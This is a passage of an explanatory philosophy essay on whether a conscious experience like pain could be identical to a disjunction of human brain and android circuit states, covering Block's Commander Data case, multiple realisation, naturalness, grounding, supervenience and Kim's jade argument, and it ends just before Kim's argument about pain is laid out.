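# Whether a conscious experience could be identical to a disjunction of biological and artificial physical states

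## The question and the case that raises it

Physicalists about consciousness hold that experiences such as pain, the taste of salt or the look of red are physical. In its simplest form, the view is that each kind of experience is identical to a kind of physical state, much as water is H2O. Suppose that a human and an android have pains that feel alike, though the human has a brain of living cells and the android has silicon chips. If the way pain feels is a physical property, which physical property do the two share?

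One candidate is the property of having either the human's brain state or the android's circuit state. Philosophers call such a property disjunctive, after "disjunction", the logician's term for an "or" statement. *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block, 2002) asks whether a physicalist could accept this answer and whether anyone could have good reason to believe it.

The way pain feels is a phenomenal property, a property of what an experience is like for its subject. An experience can have such a property without the subject observing that they are having it. Block imagines two people in pain, only one of whom is attending to being in pain, and counts both pains as conscious. He uses "physical" broadly, for whatever belongs to physics, chemistry, biology, computational theory or the parts of psychology that do not mention consciousness. Without that last restriction, the physical nature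 of consciousness might just be consciousness itself, which would make physicalism trivially true.

The claim that pain is a brain state is stronger than the claim that pain always accompanies one. Putnam (1975) illustrates the difference with light in *The nature of mental states*, which first appeared in 1967 under another title. The view that light merely accompanies electromagnetic radiation makes the same predictions as the view that light is electromagnetic radiation, but only the first leaves open what light is, if not the radiation, and why the two go together. An identity can also be true when the two terms differ in meaning. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, even though people can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules.

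If two properties are identical, nothing could have one without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example of having a mass of one kilogram and having a mass of 2.2 pounds. Likewise, if pain is a certain physical state, no creature could be in pain without being in that state.

A weaker physicalism, which Fodor (1974) calls token physicalism in *Special Sciences*, makes no such commitment. It is the claim that every individual event the sciences deal with is a physical event. A token physicalist can therefore say that the human's pain is one sort of physical event and the android's is another. Type physicalism is about the properties themselves, so only the type physicalist has to answer the question about the human and the android.

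### Roles, realisers and constitution

Sleeping pills of different chemical kinds share what Block calls dormitivity, the property of having some property or other that causes sleep. In one pill, the property that causes sleep may be being a barbiturate. Likewise, provocativity is the property of having some property or other that makes bulls angry, and according to folklore, being red is one such property. Dormitivity and provocativity are second-order properties because a thing has them by having a further, first-order property, called the realiser, that has the right effects.

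Injury causes pain, and pain causes moaning, distraction and a wish for it to stop. This pattern of causal relations among inputs, outputs and other mental states is the functional role of pain, and the physical state that fills the role in a given creature is the role's realiser in that creature. Functionalists identify pain with the second-order property of having some state that fills the role. In Putnam's early version, a machine table defined the role. The table lists the probabilities that a system in a given state, on receiving a given input, will pass into another state and produce a given output. It does not specify what the states are made of.

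Constitution is a stricter relation than realisation. Suppose that a neural state N fills the pain role in human beings, and that what fills it really is pain. Then N both realises the pain role and constitutes pain. A different creature might have what Block calls an ersatz state, which does everything pain does but lacks the feeling. That creature's physical state would realise the pain role without constituting pain. So the pain role could have many different realisers even if pain itself had only one physical constitution. An android whose circuits fill the pain role is a second case of realisation, but it is a second case of constitution only if what fills the role in the android really is pain.

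### The multiple-realisation argument

In the 1960s and early 1970s, Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and Ned Block used differences in physical make-up to argue that pain is not a physical state. Their arguments differ in detail but share the following core.

1. If pain is identical to a physical property P, then necessarily a creature is in pain when and only when it has P.
2. Creatures of different physical make-up can be in pain. A human being in pain has brain state H. Some other creature in pain has a different state, R, and lacks H.
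3. So pain is not H, because the other creature has pain without H. And pain is not R, because the human has pain without R.
4. There is no other physical property that all creatures in pain have and all other creatures lack.
5. So pain is not a physical property.

Most of the early work was on step 2. Putnam used the example of the octopus, which he was certain feels pain. A brain-state theorist has to find one physical-chemical state that can occur in the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs, but cannot occur in any creature incapable of pain. Putnam did not think this impossible. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately but have nearly the same structure, and perhaps evolution throughout the universe also produced the same physical state for pain. But he thought this an ambitious hypothesis, and the theorist needs a corresponding physical state for every other mental state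 too. If even one mental state, such as hunger, lacked one, the general theory would be false.

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States Are Not*, gave three empirical grounds. The nervous system is plastic, so after early injury a right-handed person may come to process language in the right hemisphere. Evolution often reaches similar solutions by different routes, so distantly related species may be similar in psychology without being similar in physiology. Finally, for any correspondence between mental and physical states in an organism, someone could probably build a machine with the same psychology but without that correspondence.

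William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale criticised the first of these grounds in 1999, arguing that supposed cases of multiple realisation involve small differences of function. For example, people who lack a left hemisphere learn language well but have trouble with difficult syntax. Block replies that if a creature has pain and lacks state H, then pain is not H, even if the creature's pain works somewhat differently from ours. The logic seems right, but the reply assumes that the creature has pain. Behaviour and organisation may be enough to show that a creature has hunger or can do arithmetic. With a feeling, someone could grant that the octopus or the machine has a state that plays the role of pain and still doubt that the state hurts. Block's later version of the argument is accordingly more careful. He starts from the point that we have no reason to rule out multiple realisation of our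 functional organisation, and concludes that, for all we know, experience has more than one constitution.

A disjunction could save the identity at step 4. Let P be the property of having H or R. The human and the other creature both have P. If further kinds of creature can be in pain, P can have further disjuncts, up to one for every physical state that could constitute pain. Such a property passes the test in step 1, since a creature is in pain exactly when it has one of the listed states. Passing the test does not prove that pain is P, but it means that the argument as it stands does not rule this out.

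Putnam anticipated this move and dismissed it in one sentence, writing that a theorist could define the disjunction of two states as a single physical-chemical state, but that this was ad hoc and "does not have to be taken seriously". Block and Fodor discussed it at greater length and raised three difficulties. First, almost any type of physical state might realise almost any type of mental state in some system, so there may be no separate list of physical states for each mental state. Second, even if the lists are separate, the match between a mental state and its list might be accidental rather than lawlike. Third, suppose that one physical state sometimes realises anger and sometimes pain. It then belongs on both lists, so a creature in that state would count as both angry and in pain when it is only one of them.

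The first and third difficulties seem fixable. An entry on the list can be a local state within a system with a particular kind of construction, rather than the local state alone. The lists for anger and pain will then be distinct again, as long as some physical difference in the whole system accompanies the difference between the two experiences. Block and Fodor objected that a similar repair, adding times and places to the entries, gives up on lawlike correlations. But a kind of construction is not a time or a place, and laws can readily be stated in terms of kinds of construction.

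Their second difficulty has proved more lasting. Fodor illustrated a version of it with money. People pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills and cheques, so any physical description that covers all payments must be, in Fodor's phrase, "wildly disjunctive", and he saw no chance that it would pick out a kind that physics recognises. Block himself later reported, in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996), that Jaegwon Kim's criticism of the multiple-realisation argument had led him to take very seriously the option that Putnam dismissed.

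### Commander Data

Real animals are awkward test cases for this question because an octopus, for example, differs from us in its functional organisation as well as its tissues. Block wanted a creature that differs from us only in physical make-up, or as nearly so as possible, so he used Lieutenant Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In the episode "The Measure of a Man", a hearing decides whether a man may dismantle Data even though he may not be able to reassemble him. Block ignores Data's superior reasoning and inferior emotions, and defines the rest of the case with four stipulations.

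1. Data is a superficial functional isomorph of us. His states stand in all the causal relations to one another, to inputs and to outputs that common sense recognises in ours.
2. He is *merely* a superficial isomorph. The likeness extends to common-sense psychology and whatever that likeness requires, and no further. So we have no reason to suppose that his states and ours share any physical property that could underlie a shared experience, disjunctions of unlike states aside.
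3. The realisers of his states have nothing in common with our brain mechanisms beyond what we also share with plainly mindless inorganic things, such as toasters.
4. No part of him is itself a functional isomorph of us whose activity is crucial to keeping the whole organised.

An example shows the difference between the first two stipulations. Everyone knows that pain makes people moan, so Data's counterpart of pain makes him moan. Far fewer people know the Weber-Fechner law, under which the smallest noticeable difference in a stimulus grows with the stimulus's strength, so Data may or may not obey it. Because the comparison between Data and us covers only common knowledge, no one could tell his behavior from ours without laboratory work.

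The other two stipulations remove particular reasons for doubting that he is conscious. If researchers found that the state that plays the role of pain in some android was the same state that regulates the pituitary gland in us, and that this state involves no experience in us, the case for thinking the android feels pain would be weaker, even though it would still be functionally equivalent to us. The third stipulation rules out such discoveries, so the only physical properties Data shares with us are general ones, such as having molecules.

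The fourth stipulation comes from Putnam, who denied that a creature capable of pain could be divided into parts that each had the organisation needed for pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single sufferer. The stipulation also excludes an earlier imaginary case of Block's, which Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* surveys alongside Commander Data. In that case, a billion people in China, linked by two-way radios, run an artificial body for an hour and together do the work of a brain. Many readers feel that such a system has no experiences, and Block did not want that reaction to influence their view of Data. He concedes that the fourth stipulation needs refining and offers to add another for any problematic design he has overlooked.

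Block and Fodor argued in 1972 that the evidence favours multiple realisation. Here Block says only that we have no reason to think Data impossible, and he leaves open whether Data would be conscious.

One thing the stipulations cannot do is leave Data and us with no physical property in common. Write H for the human realiser of the pain role and D for Data's. A human being in pain has H, and so has the property of having H or D. Data in the corresponding state has D, and so has it too. Logicians write the property as λx(Hx or Dx), the property of being an x such that x has H or x has D. A fifth stipulation would not get rid of it, and neither would a fiftieth. Making H and D still more unlike only makes the disjunction more heterogeneous, which is the word for a disjunctive property whose disjuncts share no relevant nondisjunctive physical property. (Weighing one kilogram or two kilograms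 is disjunctive but not heterogeneous, since both disjuncts are masses.)

Sharing a disjunctive property is easy. A person in pain and a toaster share the property of having H or a heating element, and nobody would conclude that they feel alike. So the fact that the human and the android share a disjunctive property is no evidence that they share an experience. But if they do share one, the physicalist can identify it with that property.

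### Realism, naturalism and the disjunctive answer

Data presents no puzzle for the philosophers Block calls deflationists. They think we can analyze consciousness in terms of function, thought or representation just by reflecting on the concept. If being in pain means having a state that plays the pain role, then Data is in pain, and the role is what he shares with us.

Block writes for phenomenal realists, who hold that consciousness is real and that no armchair analysis of this sort captures it. They don't object to scientific reduction, but they allow that there may be facts about who is conscious that we couldn't discover even if we knew all the functional facts. They also treat the word "pain" differently from "water". A liquid on another planet that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry is not water. If a Martian's state feels like pain, however, then on the realist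 view it is pain, whatever the Martian is made of. A physicalist who is also a phenomenal realist therefore can't conclude that Data feels no pain merely from the fact that he is made of silicon.

Most of these realists, including Block, are also naturalists. Naturalism, in his sense, treats physicalism as the default view, supported by background considerations unless something overturns it. He thinks the indirect evidence for physicalism is impressive but the direct evidence is slight. His naturalism also covers similarities between experiences, so if two creatures feel the same, the default view is that the sameness has a scientific nature. It is therefore not enough for a token physicalist to find one physical event in the human and another in the android.

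A naturalist who wasn't a realist could let the functional role settle the matter, and a realist who wasn't a naturalist could say that human and android share something nonphysical. Someone who holds both views has to say that, if Data feels pain as we do, the similarity is real and presumably physical, even though the stipulations rule out every obvious physical candidate in the machinery. The remaining candidates include the common-sense functional role, which a realist might identify with pain as a scientific hypothesis (Block calls this superficialism), and the disjunction of the human and android physical states.

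Block uses "Disjunctivism" for the form of physicalism that allows consciousness to be a physical state that is disjunctive by the standards of physics. (Philosophers of perception use the same word for the unrelated view that seeing a thing and hallucinating it are fundamentally different kinds of state.) If Data is conscious, Disjunctivism allows that the experience he shares with us is the property of having either his electronic realiser or our electrochemical one. This is an identity claim, like the claim that light is electromagnetic radiation. A disjunctivist about pain thinks that the feeling of pain is identical to having one or the other of those states.

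## Whether a unified property can be a disunified one

An obvious objection to the disjunctive answer is that it identifies one thing with two. Everyone in pain seems to share a single feature, the way pain feels, but "the human's brain state or the android's circuit state" looks like two features joined by "or". The strength of the objection depends on what makes something one property rather than two.

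### When a property is disjunctive

Let B be a neural state that constitutes pain in human beings. Block's example of the neural basis of an experience is a certain oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus, taken from Francis Crick and Christof Koch's theory of vision, and B could be something of that sort. Let S be the state of Commander Data's silicon chips that plays the same role, and suppose that S constitutes pain in him. For simplicity, suppose also that nothing else could constitute pain.

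For any two properties F and G, the disjunctive property is

λx(Fx or Gx).

The Greek letter lambda turns a description into the name of a property, so that "λxFx" reads "the property of being an x such that x is F", which is a long way of saying F-ness. A thing has the disjunctive property exactly when it is F, or is G, or is both. The disjunctivist's claim is therefore

pain = λx(Bx or Sx).

The definition settles who has the property but not whether the property is disjunctive in any interesting sense, because anyone can put an "or" into any description. For example, a person has B exactly when she either has B and is over forty or has B and is not over forty, but nobody would conclude from this that B is two states.

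We can remove an "or" from a description by coining a word. Suppose "blick" means having B or S. A human and an android who are both in pain are then both blick, but the new word doesn't make them any more alike. We can also make B look disjunctive. Call a creature "snib" if it has B and is over forty or has S and is not, and "bins" if it has S and is over forty or has B and is not. People who grew up with these words would have to explain B as "being snib and over forty, or bins and not over forty". Nelson Goodman made this sort of reversal famous in the 1950s with his invented colour words "grue" and "bleen". So we can't tell from grammar alone which properties are disjunctive.

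To call "B or S" heterogeneous is to say that B and S share no *relevant* nondisjunctive physical property. The word "relevant" is needed because both involve things with mass. In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* (2015), Block counts a shared physical property as relevant only if it could explain the shared experience without forcing us to attribute experience to things that have none. Mass fails this test because toasters, which have no experience, also have mass.

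Block admits that some vagueness remains. Two people can agree that neural properties X and Y are distinct and fill the same role, and still disagree about whether they are variants of one property or two substantially different ones. The stipulations about Commander Data settle this question in his case, but it would be open for a human and an octopus.

The list of disjuncts also has to be closed. Block illustrates this with sleeping pills in his later paper. Suppose someone identifies dormitivity with the property of being phenobarbital, or being diazepam, or... The dots presumably mean "or having some other property that causes sleep". But then the list is just the second-order property again, with two examples at the front. If we delete the dots, the list no longer matches dormitivity, because a third compound that caused sleep would be dormitive without being on it. Block thinks the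 mismatch would remain even if the laws of nature allowed only two such compounds, since a third, had it existed, would still have been dormitive.

A disjunctivist about pain therefore has to name every physical state that could be pain, including those that no creature has ever been in. She can't write "B or S or whatever else plays the pain role", because that is functionalism, or "B or S or whatever else hurts", because that uses the property she is trying to identify.

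### Universals, naturalness and overlap

In *Universals and Scientific Realism* (1978), David Armstrong rejected disjunctive properties altogether. He believed in universals, features that are literally the same in everything that has them. Suppose that one thing is F but not G, and another is G but not F. The description "F or G" is true of both, but Armstrong thought it would be absurd to infer from this that they are the same in some respect. The human has B but not S, and Data has S but not B. So on Armstrong's view, the description "B or S" is true of both but picks out nothing that is the same in both.

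The description can still be true even if no universal corresponds to it. Data's having S makes it true that he has B or S, and we don't need a further, disjunctive feature of him to account for it. Meinertsen (2020) defends an argument of this kind from truthmaking (the relation between a truth and whatever in the world makes it true), though he grants that the argument is only as good as the notion of truthmaking. He also defends arguments from Armstrong's writings, one of which starts from the truism that a universal is strictly identical in all its instances. Antony (2003), in *Who's afraid of disjunctive properties?*, rejects that argument, and Meinertsen replies that her objection fails.

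The truism doesn't seem strong enough to decide the case. If there is such a feature as having B or S, it is strictly identical in the human and in Data, like any other feature they share. Armstrong's argument depends on the further claim that the two are not really alike in having it. This is easy to accept for most disjunctions, such as "B or a heating element". But the disjunctivist says that the human and Data are alike, because both are in pain and being in pain is having B or S. Anyone who insists that having B or S doesn't make them alike is assuming that pain is something else.

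But someone who accepts Armstrong's conclusion on other grounds, such as the argument from truthmaking, will find it hard to be a disjunctivist. They could say that "pain" is a loose word that covers two universals, as many philosophers would say about "game" or "furniture". But a phenomenal realist can't say this about how pain feels, at least if Data's pain and ours feel alike.

David Lewis took a more permissive view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that there is a property for every class of possible things, however miscellaneous, so having B or S is a property. Philosophers call properties in this sense abundant, in contrast to the sparse properties that account for real resemblances, which are Armstrong's and Meinertsen's subject. Lewis distinguished among abundant properties by how natural they are. A few, such as the charge of a particle, are perfectly natural.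 The longer and more complicated another property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is.

B already ranks low on this measure. Francescotti (2014), in *Physicalism and the Mind*, points out that if mental states have many neural realisers, neural states have many molecular ones, and molecular states many subatomic ones. Two people with the same oscillation in the same circuits will have differently arranged molecules. A definition of B in terms of fundamental particles would therefore be an enormous disjunction. If it took ten million words, and the definition of S took another ten million, "B or S" would take twenty million and one. If a physicalist can identify pain with B despite the first ten million words, the second ten million don't seem a decisive reason against identifying it with "B or S".

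Lewis also holds that natural properties make the things that have them resemble each other. The molecular arrangements that count as B vary widely, but the brains that have it are alike in ways neuroscientists can describe, such as which cells fire together and at what rate. By stipulation, Data's chips don't share this likeness. The instances of "B or S" therefore fall into two clusters, each fairly uniform, with no such physical likeness between them. This seems to explain what is wrong with the disjunction better than its length does. It also means that a physicalist can object to "B or S" without having to object to B, even though both are disjunctive by the standards of particle physics.

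In *Disjunctive Properties: Multiple Realizations* (2001), Lenny Clapp proposed a less strict test, under which a disjunctive property can be genuine if its disjuncts overlap in what they enable their bearers to do. B and S pass easily, because Block defined the case so that both have the effects people ordinarily expect pain to have. "B or a heating element" would presumably fail, or pass only because of some trivial shared effect, such as giving off warmth.

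It isn't clear that passing this test helps the disjunctivist. B and S share the common-sense role of pain, so if their disjunction has unity, it gets that unity from the role. A disjunctivist who then says that the role is what the human and Data share has become a functionalist. One who still says that they share the physical disjunction needs to explain why B and S belong together without appealing to what they both do. Clapp's test therefore gives a reason to think that "B or S" is a respectable property, but a weaker reason to think that something physical makes it respectable.

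### The objection from unity

Block considers the objection by asking how a unitary phenomenal property could be identical to a nonunitary physical one.

1. The way pain feels is a unitary property. Creatures that share it are alike in a single respect.
2. The property of having B or S is not unitary. A creature with B and a creature with S need not be alike in any single respect.
3. If two properties are identical, then whatever is true of one is true of the other.
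4. So the way pain feels is not the property of having B or S.

The principle in line 3 is Leibniz's law, which disjunctivists accept. The argument is also valid if "unitary" means the same thing throughout. Block replies that it need not, because a property may count as unitary by mental standards although it is nonunitary by physical ones. He says we already allow this for properties in economics, sociology and meteorology, and he sees no reason to exclude the mind.

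Fodor's payments are a good illustration because they obey economic generalisations but have no single physical description. Meteorology seems less useful. Storms on Earth and Jupiter involve different gases, but both are moving fluids, and a physicist could describe what their motions have in common without using the word "or". That makes storms more like temperature, which very different substances can share, than like Data and us.

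A comparison from arithmetic shows how the reply is meant to answer the objection from Leibniz's law. The number 128 isn't round in decimal notation, but it is round in binary, where it is written 10000000. This doesn't mean there are two numbers, because "round" is incomplete until we specify a notation. Once we do, everything true of the number under one numeral is true of it under the other. If "unitary" is incomplete in the same way, then "pain is unitary by mental standards" and "having B or S is nonunitary by physical standards" can both be true of one property.

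To restore the argument, the objector has to use the same standard of unity in both premises. If the standard is physical, the claim that pain is unitary means that all creatures in pain share a nondisjunctive physical property. If the standard is mental, the claim that "B or S" is not unitary means that creatures with B and creatures with S don't feel alike. Disjunctivists deny both claims, so in either case the objector has assumed what needed proof. Leibniz's law also allows inference in both directions. If pain is the property of having B or S, and pain is unitary, then we can draw the surprising conclusion that having B or S is unitary.

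Leibniz's law doesn't apply to how things seem under different descriptions, so how pain seems can't break the tie. Pain seems simple to anyone who has it, and the disjunction doesn't seem simple to anyone who thinks about it, but they could still be identical. Water is H2O, even though water seems simple to someone who knows no chemistry and H2O doesn't seem simple to someone who does.

Block's treatment of subjective and objective ways of thinking gives some support to this part of the reply. He can think of a cramp in his leg as a sudden muscle contraction, or he can attend to the experience and think of the cramp as *this* thing in his leg. These are two concepts of one cramp, and only the second involves the experience. He argues that we can also have an objective and a subjective concept of the cramp *feeling*, and concludes that subjectivity and objectivity belong to concepts and not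 to the properties they pick out. A disjunctivist could treat simplicity similarly, saying that we have a simple concept of pain because we can pick it out by feeling it, and a complicated concept of the same property because physicists have to describe it state by state.

For a phenomenal realist, the unity of pain can't be only a feature of our concepts. If it were, the likeness between Data's pain and ours might be no more than our habit of applying one concept to both, just as we could apply the word "blick" to both. Block's realist thinks the likeness exists whether or not anyone has a word or a concept for it. So the disjunctivist has to take the strange but consistent position that the two creatures really are alike, though physicists can say how they are alike only by giving a list.

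An opponent can still reject the claim that unity is relative to a point of view. Lewis meant naturalness to be a feature of properties that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary or interests. If pain is highly natural and "B or S" is not, then by Leibniz's law they are different properties. The disjunctivist's best answer is probably to deny that pain is highly natural. We know from experience that pains resemble each other, but it is hard to see how we could know from experience that the property they share has a short definition in fundamental terms. If pain were identical to B alone, it would already be very unnatural, and few people count that against ordinary brain-state theories.

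Block also concedes that, on some views deserving the name "naturalism", a disjunctive basis for consciousness would be metaphysically defective. His own naturalist doesn't hold such a view, because as a phenomenal realist she has to leave open whether physically different creatures might feel alike. The reply therefore shows that a philosopher who objects to a disjunctive basis needs the principle that every real resemblance has a single physical nature, since the difference between "one" and "two" isn't enough to support the objection. It doesn't refute a philosopher who holds that principle.

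### What would make two pains alike

A consistent identity might still leave something out. Suppose that Data and a human being have each hurt a hand, and their pains feel the same. In his later paper, Block argues that a reductive physicalist has to do more than find some physical state in each creature. Whenever two experiences feel alike, they have to do so *in virtue of* some physical similarity. In the terminology he takes from Kit Fine, the physical similarity has to ground the phenomenal one. (The Canberra Plan of the paper's title is a programme, associated with Lewis and others, that defines a mental state by its role and then looks for the physical state that fills the role.)

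One fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first, which requires more than the two always holding together. The standard example is Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Neither could exist without the other, but the set exists because Socrates does, not the other way around.

Block uses the notion to separate two doctrines that are both called physicalism. Ontological physicalism holds that nothing immaterial exists. Metaphysical physicalism holds that what all pains have in common, and what makes them pains, is a physical property. Either could be true without the other. If our minds had an immaterial attachment used only to communicate with angels, ontological physicalism would be false, but the ground of pain might still be physical. And even if nothing immaterial existed, there might be no physical property that makes all pains alike.

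An objection from Block applies to the proposal that "B or S" is the ground. He imagines a physicalist who explains why two people's pains feel the same by pointing out that their realisers both belong to one heterogeneous disjunction, though each person has a different disjunct. Block writes that this gives "no physicalistic explanation at all".

The human has the property of having B or S because she has B, and Data has it because he has S. Her having B is a fact about her neurons that doesn't involve him, and his having S doesn't involve her. Together, these facts amount to two creatures being in different physical states. The person in pain and the toaster also satisfy a disjunction in this way, but they don't feel alike. So merely satisfying the same disjunction can't explain a likeness between two things, and there has to be something special about this one.

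A disjunctivist can reply that "B or S" is special because it is pain, and "B or a heating element" is not. If pain is identical to "B or S", it follows that the two creatures share an experience.

1. Pain is the property of having B or S.
2. The human has B, so she has B or S.
3. Data has S, so he has B or S.
4. So both are in pain.

She could add that it is a mistake to ask for a ground at all. Block himself points out that, unlike grounding, identity is symmetrical. If heat is molecular motion, then molecular motion is heat, but if heat is grounded in molecular motion, then molecular motion isn't grounded in heat. On the usual view that nothing grounds itself, pain can't be grounded in the property it is identical to. The likeness between the two pains would be a physical likeness, rather than one that holds in virtue of a physical likeness.

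It seems right that an identity theorist can refuse the word "ground", but she can't so easily refuse the demand that the physical side of the identity be a resemblance between the things that share it. Any two things share countless abundant properties, since we can always join a description of one to a description of the other with an "or". The derivation above shows that the human and Data both fall under the description "B or S", and line 1 guarantees that whatever falls under it is in pain. Sharing "B or S" counts as a resemblance only because of the word "pain" in that line, not because of anything we know about B and S.

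A canister of hydrogen and a canister of oxygen can have the same temperature, although their molecules are different, because the average kinetic energy of the molecules is the same in both. We can describe and measure this physical similarity without mentioning heat. Block credits Kim with observing in 1972 that pain might also have a physical basis, one abstract enough for humans and octopuses to share. If it does, the physicalist doesn't need a disjunction. The disjunctive answer is for the case in which no such abstract property exists, and the physicalist then has no shared physical property to explain pain as average kinetic energy explains temperature.

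The comparison with economics doesn't help on this point. Coins, cheques and shells are physically different, but they are all payments because of the role people give them. A disjunctivist who is a phenomenal realist does not think pain is a role, so she can't explain the unity of pain in that way. Block's examples from the special sciences show that something can be one kind of thing for economists and many kinds for physicists, but not that two *experiences* could be alike when neither a common physical nature nor a common role makes them so.

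In the 2015 paper, Block contrasts the feel of a pain with gregariousness. Gregarious people may have nothing in common except how they behave, and we don't expect to find anything deeper. But if a Martian had an experience that felt exactly like one's own present pain, Block thinks it would be much less plausible that the similarity had no deep physical basis.

Block appears to have become less tolerant of disjunctivism. In *The Harder Problem* he insists that the view has no logical flaw and is suspect only because we can't see how anyone could know it to be true. A physicalist would therefore still have options if Data were conscious, though not comfortable ones. In the 2015 paper he sets heterogeneous disjunctions aside when he describes what Data shares with us, and says that if Data feels as we do, metaphysical dualism follows at once. He refers to the earlier paper for the point about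 explanation, so he may not think his view has changed. But doubting that a disjunction could be what makes two experiences alike goes beyond doubting that we could know it.

This doubt would remain even if Antony were right, against Armstrong, that disjunctive properties exist. The human and Data would then share a real property, but sharing it might not amount to feeling alike.

### Identity and supervenience

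Many physicalists avoid the puzzle by claiming only that the mental supervenes on the physical, not that the two are identical. Supervenience means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, so if two creatures are exactly alike physically, either both are in pain or neither is. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers recommended that philosophers discuss consciousness in terms of supervenience because he found that talk of identity caused confusion.

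Data and the human differ physically, but we are supposing that their pain feels the same. Supervenience allows this, because it rules out only mental differences without physical ones. Block compares the case to adding. An electronic calculator, a hydraulic machine and a schoolchild can all add two to a number. If one thing can add and another can't, they must differ physically, so adding supervenes on the physical. But nobody expects circuits, pipes and neurons to share a physical property that makes them all adders, because adding is obviously a matter of function. Block even imagines adding machines that work by means of souls, which would still be adders because they perform the same function.

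Wrongness is another of his examples. If one act is wrong and another isn't, they must also differ in some other way, but it would be odd to look for a physical property that all wrong acts share and that makes them wrong.

None of this is puzzling as long as the claim is about supervenience. It becomes puzzling when someone says that the likeness between two pains *is* a physical likeness, because that raises the question of which one. Block concludes that Chalmers's preferred framework hides the problem that Data raises. We can still ask, in terms of supervenience, how a single phenomenal property can depend on such a mixed collection of physical ones, but adding depends on a mixed collection too, and someone considering only supervenience has no reason to find pain any stranger.

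The weaker claim also has a problem. Francescotti argues that if mental properties are not physical, it is a mystery why physical facts should guarantee mental ones as firmly as physicalism requires. An identity would remove this mystery without any further link between the physical facts and pain. If pain is the property of having B or S, two creatures alike in every physical property are alike in whether they have B or S, and so in whether they are in pain. This gives physicalists a reason to want an identity, even a disjunctive one.

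The two positions are also closer than they look. Suppose that supervenience holds across all possible creatures, not just actual ones. Suppose also that we describe every possible creature in pain in complete physical detail, including the physical properties it lacks, and join these descriptions with "or". Every possible creature in pain satisfies the resulting disjunction, because its own description is on the list. Any creature that satisfies the disjunction is physically exactly like some creature in pain, so by supervenience it is in pain too. Supervenience this strong therefore guarantees that there is a physical disjunction, though perhaps an infinite one, that applies to all and only the creatures in pain. The construction is familiar from Kim's work on supervenience.

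On Lewis's conception of abundant properties, a property is just a class of possible things, so properties that belong to exactly the same possible things are the same property. Pain is then identical to a physical disjunction that covers exactly its possible instances. Someone who distinguishes properties more finely, as Block does when he separates Socrates from the set containing only Socrates, can accept the construction of this disjunction but deny that being in pain consists in satisfying it. The same construction would produce a physical disjunction for being an adder, and nobody thinks that disjunction is what adding is.

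## Jade and whether a disjunction can be a scientific kind

Even if having B or S is a property, and creatures have it exactly when they are in pain, it may not be a property that any science could study. Zoologists can learn about whales in general by examining a few dozen of them, but nobody could learn about things that are whales or teaspoons this way, because facts about whales aren't evidence about teaspoons. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that heterogeneous disjunctions have this defect, and that so does any property that, by law, occurs exactly when such a disjunction does. If he is right, and pain is the property of having B or S, then science couldn't study pain either.

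### Generalising about jade

Kim began with a gap in Fodor's 1974 argument. Fodor held that a heterogeneous disjunction is not a kind, meaning roughly a property that appears in the laws of some science. Kim asked why such a disjunction couldn't appear in a law. It would be circular to answer that laws contain only kinds, since the only reason for denying that the disjunction is a kind was that it can't appear in laws. Calling it "wildly disjunctive" doesn't explain why it can't, either. Kim looked for an independent reason and found one in the way we confirm laws.

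Scientists test a limited number of cases and draw conclusions about the rest. This works when a property is projectible, meaning that what we find in some things with the property gives us reason to expect the same in others. Being copper is projectible, so if ten pieces of copper conduct electricity, the eleventh probably will too. But Kim could verify that all the coins in his pocket are copper only by looking at every one, because being a coin in his pocket isn't projectible.

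People once took jade for a single mineral, but the word covers two. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, with a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, with a density of about 3.0. Suppose that a laboratory tests ten thousand pieces of jade, without noticing that they are all jadeite, and finds every one denser than 3.2. The results are excellent evidence about jadeite but no evidence about nephrite. If the laboratory concludes that all jade is denser than 3.2, the first piece of nephrite it tests will be a counterexample.

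Kim's own example was "Jade is green". Some jade is white, but his point doesn't depend on whether the generalisation is true. If all jade were green but we had only examined jadeite, we would still have no right to be confident that nephrite is green. "Jade is green" would really be two laws, one for each mineral. As with a single law, it would be true that if this pebble were jade it would be green, because both minerals would be green. But our samples would support only the law about jadeite.

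Kim also gave a more general argument. Suppose that observations of many Fs, all of them G, have confirmed "All Fs are G", and let H be any other property.

1. Every observed F also has the property of being F or H. So if that property is projectible, the same observations confirm "Everything that is F or H is G".
2. "Everything that is F or H is G" entails "All Hs are G".
3. Whatever a well-confirmed statement entails is itself well confirmed.
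4. So observations of Fs alone have confirmed "All Hs are G".

A medical example of Block's shows that the conclusion is absurd. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped all 50,000 people with arthritis who took it. Since each of them had arthritis, each of them also had "arthritis or lupus". If "arthritis or lupus" were projectible, we could conclude from these cases that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though none of the 50,000 had lupus.

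Line 3 needs careful handling because a looser principle, that evidence for a statement is evidence for everything it entails, implies with one other plausible assumption that anything confirms anything. Block avoids this by counting a generalisation as well confirmed only if the evidence bears on all of it. But on that reading the arthritis patients obviously don't confirm the generalisation about arthritis or lupus, so the argument adds less than it seemed to. Block concedes that Kim's principle is not very far from the conclusion, but says this is no problem if the principle is true.

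Here too, a kind can be described with "or" and still figure in a law. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet "All emeralds are green" is a good law. Kim explains this by saying that emeralds from different continents are alike in the ways that matter, while jadeite and nephrite, as far as we have reason to believe, are not. We expect similar things to behave similarly, but the things a disjunction covers may not be similar.

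### Generalising about pain

Kim's psychological example is the generalisation that sharp pains given at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose thousands of experiments have confirmed this, all on human beings. Every subject was in pain and also had B, so the records are like the laboratory's records of jade in which every piece was jadeite.

Kim imagined applying the result to Martians, but we can use Data instead. Common sense has no settled view about pains at random intervals, so Data's superficial likeness to us doesn't guarantee that he will react as we do. Kim assumed, as most functionalists do, that psychological regularities hold because of physical ones. If human beings become anxious, it is because of how B connects with the rest of the human brain. S is in a different machine with different connections, so finding the result in people doesn't justify expecting it in Data.

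With some help from Block's exposition, we can set out Kim's argument as follows.

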